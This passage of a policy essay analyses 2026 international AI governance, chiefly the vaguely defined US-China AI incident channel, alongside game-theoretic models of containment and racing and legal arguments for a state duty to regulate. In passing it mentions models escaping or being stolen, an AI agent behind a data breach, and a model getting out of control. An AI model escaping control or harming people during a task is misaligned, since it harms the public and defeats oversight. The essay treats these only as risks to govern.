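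The UN General Assembly created its panel and dialogue on AI without a vote in August 2025. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against them.

The EU has the strictest rules that reach across borders. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, wherever they are headquartered. The EU's power over these companies resembles a host country's power over foreign banks, but it may not cover a model that a company is still testing in its home country.

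Trump announced the White House accord at the end of September, while rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). These commitments are more concrete than anything in the summit declarations, but companies are not legally required to meet the deadline.

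### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The agreement between the United States and China matters most because a limit that either ignored would achieve little. It began as a side topic in trade talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the talks on it left out American controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had held separate talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed.

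During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the agreement on the evening of 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for all AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use this name, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

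Neither text defines an incident. At the talks in Manhattan, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The published agreement omits even that narrower wording. The convention that governments adopted after Chernobyl shows what a fuller agreement would contain.

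| Question | Nuclear notification convention, 1986 | US-China channel, as published |
|---|---|---|
| What calls for a warning? | A radioactive release that could affect another country's safety | Not defined |
| How soon? | "Forthwith" | No deadline |
| What must the warning contain? | Time, place and nature of the accident | Not defined |
| Who handles it? | Contact points in each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Not announced |
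| What follows? | Further data, and help on request under a companion treaty | Not defined |

Bessent described the plan in more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. The channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, and the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary listed none of these topics. It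 also noted that neither side had said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not publicly fill these gaps. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day, at the Asia-Pacific summit that had brought him to China, he opposed global rules that could control or stifle the technology. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global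 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Bessent reported the most definite result, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's report records only Xi's general appeal for human control, and "involved" is vague enough to cover an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target that an AI system has chosen. Even with stricter wording, neither country could check what happens in the other's command posts.

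The channel can be useful even if its terms are vague. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, without listing the events that called for its use. Only in 1971 did they agree to notify each other at once of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation that could start a war. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack, according to EconoTimes. A working channel reduces that danger even without such criteria. The US and China also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

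The comparison with the hotline fails in one important respect, because a president would soon hear about a nuclear explosion, but a company may be the only one that knows what its AI agent has done, as the Medicare breach showed. The channel therefore needs rules inside each country that make companies report such incidents to their government, and neither government's September announcement mentioned any. A government that does know may also hesitate to warn its main rival, since doing so would reveal that one of its models has got out of control.

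### Which protections AI needs, and how each could fail

How hard it is to reach an agreement depends on how countries' efforts combine. AI involves at least three different tasks: containing dangerous models, learning how to make them safe, and holding back from a race.

Containment comes close to the smallest-effort rule. Suppose five countries each have a developer whose model could do serious harm if it escaped or was stolen. If the yearly chance of escape or theft is 1% in four of them and 20% in the fifth, the chance that at least one model gets out in a given year is about 23%. If the four careful countries halve their risks, the total falls only to about 22%, but if the careless one halves its risk, the total falls to about 14%. The likely failure is that one country cannot or will not keep up, so the others have good reason to help it. The example overstates the danger by assuming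 that all five models are equally dangerous. A careless country whose models are years behind adds less danger, so for now containment depends on the few countries with the strongest developers.

Safety research follows the best-effort rule, because a reliable method of controlling advanced AI would have to be invented only once. Each capable country might wait for another to pay for it. This seems the least worrying of the three problems, since the United States and China each have so much at stake that either could sensibly fund the research alone. The difficulty comes afterwards if the method makes models slower or more expensive, because every developer has to accept those drawbacks and the result again depends on the most careless one. Some research may also help its owner build stronger models, which is a reason to keep it secret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes,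 suggests that the American and Chinese governments start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information.

Countries can limit a race only if they all hold back. Suppose that two countries each receive 10 if both hold back. A country that races alone takes 6 from the other, but if either country races, there is some chance of a disaster in which each loses 100.

| What leaders believe about the chance of disaster | Both hold back | You race alone | Both race | You hold back alone |
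|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 11 | 5 | −1 |
| 20% | 10 | −4 | −10 | −16 |

Leaders who put the chance at 5% will race whatever the other side does, because racing gets them 11 rather than 10 if the other side holds back, and 5 rather than −1 if it races. This is a free-riding problem, and a promise will not solve it. Leaders who put the chance above 6% want to hold back as long as the other side does, but would still race if they suspected it of racing. At 20%, for example, they would then get −10 by racing and −16 by holding back. This is a coordination problem, and trustworthy inspection might be enough to solve it. Two governments with identical interests can therefore fail to agree for different reasons, depending on how great they believe the danger is.

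Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people could lose control of it. In the threshold game, this kind of uncertainty led players to pledge generously and contribute little. Each new AI model offers a definite advantage and adds an unknown, perhaps tiny, share of the risk. If the same pattern holds, governments should find it easy to declare that AI must remain under human control and hard to agree where to stop. They have made that declaration without agreeing on a stopping point. But an ordinary race would produce the same result, so the record does not show that uncertainty is the cause. If the UN panel managed to narrow the range of expert opinion, that could test the idea, although the experiments suggest that the range would have to narrow a lot.

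### Four explanations for the missing limits

Governments might avoid binding limits because officials want to escape blame, because each country hopes that others will take on the burden, because rivals fear losing ground to each other, or because leaders doubt that the danger is large. Any of these reasons would lead to few rules, but what would change a government's mind depends on which one applies.

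| Explanation | What would bring the government to accept limits |
|---|---|
| Blame avoidance | A public scandal, even one that reveals nothing new about the danger |
| Free riding | An enforceable rule that makes others do their share |
| Strategic rivalry | A rule that leaves its lead over the rival intact |
| Sincere doubt | Convincing evidence of the danger, even if the public never hears of it |

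Rivalry has the most direct evidence, because American officials keep giving it as their reason. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails after the September summit, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. If the main concern were containing the danger, one might expect the United States to offer to help China secure those models. Three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for Chinese companies.

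Rivalry can lead a government to refuse an agreement that would benefit its own country. Suppose a joint limit would be worth 10 to the United States and 14 to China, and American leaders count each unit of Chinese gain as a loss of 0.8 to themselves. They would subtract 11.2 from the American gain of 10, see a net loss of 1.2, and refuse, although Americans would be 10 better off. An incident channel hardly affects who is ahead, so leaders who reason this way could still accept one. This fits what the two governments have and haven't agreed. It also casts some doubt on Xi's calls for shared rules. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips, and the country that is behind has the most to gain from slowing its rival, whether or not its leaders fear the technology.

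Rivalry is a weaker explanation for why the United States rejects rules elsewhere. It voted against the UN panel's members and has asked the G20 not to govern AI, though most G20 members don't threaten its lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That sounds more like a fifth explanation, the general hostility to international bodies that contributed to the US withdrawal from the WHO.

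Doubt about the danger would explain both the domestic and the international record. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 1% is being honest in refusing a burdensome limit, and may be right. However, Trump also said at the Asia-Pacific summit that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. A leader who wants to win the AI race also has a motive to believe that racing is safe, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that motive produced the belief.

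The American response to the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of whether doubt about a danger holds governments back. Officials acted on private evidence of a specific danger, without a scandal to force them, which suggests that doubt does matter and that better evidence could change policy. But the remedy protected American networks and gave China no advantage. The test would have been much more informative if the remedy had meant slowing American AI development.

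Free riding probably explains more about other countries than about the United States and China. A government with no leading AI developer gives up almost nothing by signing a summit declaration, and it benefits from tests that the British or American institute pays for. The United States and China would suffer so much from an AI disaster that they have strong national reasons to prevent one. A free rider would also want rules that bound everyone else, but the Trump administration opposes such rules in principle rather than negotiating over its share of the burden.

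Blame avoidance seems to explain the form of the agreements better than it explains the absence of others. No one can prove that a government failed to report an incident if nobody has defined "incident". The White House accord makes companies responsible for their own safety teams and auditors, so after a failure an official can say that the company broke its word. The announcements also came after what *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* describes as weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation, when being seen to act had some value. But first agreements between rivals are usually vague, and Trump announced his opposition to regulation from a summit stage, which an official who feared blame for an accident would be unlikely to do.

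The United States and China could publish what counts as an incident and which office must answer. Doing so would not slow anyone's research, would bind both sides equally, and would require them only to accept that accidents happen, as recent events have shown. If they still have not done so after several rounds of talks, rivalry and free riding will look like weaker explanations for this gap, and blame avoidance or lack of interest like stronger ones. However, they may have agreed on thresholds in confidence to avoid telling hackers what they watch for. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

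### Whether an incident would bring agreement

Fear of blame has also produced agreements. It probably helped bring about the Basel Accord, at a time when bank regulators faced blame for both weak banks and strict rules.

An American president could end up in the same position over AI. If a model built in California seriously harmed Americans, voters would ask why the government had not prevented it. But if the president imposed new guardrails on American companies alone, critics would say the president was handing the lead to China. A rule that bound both countries would address both complaints, so the president would have a personal reason to negotiate one. This would work best if inspectors could show that China was keeping the rule, because otherwise critics could still say the president was giving China the lead.

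If the harmful model were Chinese, the president could more easily shift the blame. During the quarrel over Covid-19, governments quickly turned to blaming each other, and they agreed on little afterwards. The United States might respond with tighter chip controls and a ban on Chinese models, which voters could see at once, like a closed border. The smaller incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence on whether such harm prompts governments to cooperate or regulate. The Medicare breach led Australia to promise a regulator, and the United States and China agreed on their channel during a summer and autumn of bad news about AI agents. But the trade talks and the summit were going ahead anyway, so the incidents may have affected only the agenda.

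Agreements that follow a disaster also tend to address the most embarrassing part of it. The 1986 nuclear convention responded to the Soviet silence over Chernobyl by requiring governments to notify others of accidents. Governments took until 1994 to adopt a treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. After an AI incident, governments would probably again agree first on a duty to notify, and on limits to dangerous development much later or not at all.

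### Writing the treaty before the crisis

In March 2026 Chatham House, a policy institute in London, proposed that governments prepare treaty texts in advance, along with crisis mandates that specify which body may do what in an emergency. Political will after a disaster may last only a few months, which is too short to draft a treaty from scratch.

Chernobyl supports this idea more than it might seem to. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on which radioactive releases countries should report and what information they should give. Governments had left the guidelines voluntary, but they could build on them after the explosion. Negotiators for the Pandemic Agreement, in contrast, started only in December 2021, almost two years into the pandemic, and still have not finished. A mandate might also have settled the Security Council's 2020 dispute over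 its remit.

Nobody knows what the first serious AI emergency will look like, so a text drafted in advance may not fit it. Australia's procedures for malicious hacking, for example, did not suit the Medicare breach. Several short texts, each on a single duty such as warning, preserving records or switching off a system, would be easier to adapt than one complete treaty. Officials also get little credit for preventive work such as drafting, and a text written only by experts would leave out the bargains that make governments sign. Governments had already discussed the reactor guidelines, which avoided some of these problems.

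A government could also abuse emergency powers by declaring an AI emergency to seize a company's technology or silence critics online. Giving an international body the power to order a shutdown would frighten the countries whose consent matters most. Defining the trigger narrowly and letting the powers expire after a fixed period would help. The most serious problem would remain, however, because a plan that waits for an incident to make agreement possible protects people only from later disasters, and some researchers fear that the first could be impossible to recover from.

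### Whether states already have a duty to regulate AI

The law scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that if experts think there is a real chance that AI could cause human extinction, states already have a duty to regulate it, without any new treaty. They start from the right to life in human rights treaties, which requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. They combine this with the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a grave danger does not excuse inaction.

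A second legal argument rests on a state's duty not to let its territory become a source of harm to other states. The International Court of Justice applied that duty in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. In 2025 the court advised that states must take proper care to protect the climate, which includes regulating private companies. On this reasoning, a country that lets a developer in its territory build a dangerous AI system owes care to everyone the system could affect.

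Even if the duty exists, it is hard to say what would breach it. Proper care means making a reasonable effort rather than following a particular rule, and the American government could cite the White House accord and its auditors as evidence of that effort. The climate opinion also rested on decades of broadly agreed science, whereas experts disagree widely about extinction from AI, and a government that sincerely doubts the danger will deny that it is foreseeable. The United States has long disputed that the precautionary principle is binding law, and it maintains that its main human rights treaty protects people only on its own territory, which would exclude most of those at risk. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so other countries could not normally sue either one there without its consent.

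National courts may offer more. In 2019 the Dutch supreme court relied on the right to life to order the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster, and rejected the defence that one small country's emissions made no difference. A similar judgment on AI would deprive officials of one of their most useful excuses, that acting alone is pointless. It would also make clear that the government has to answer for a failure. But courts are most likely to reach such judgments in countries with independent judges and strong human rights law, and few of the most powerful AI developers are based in those countries.
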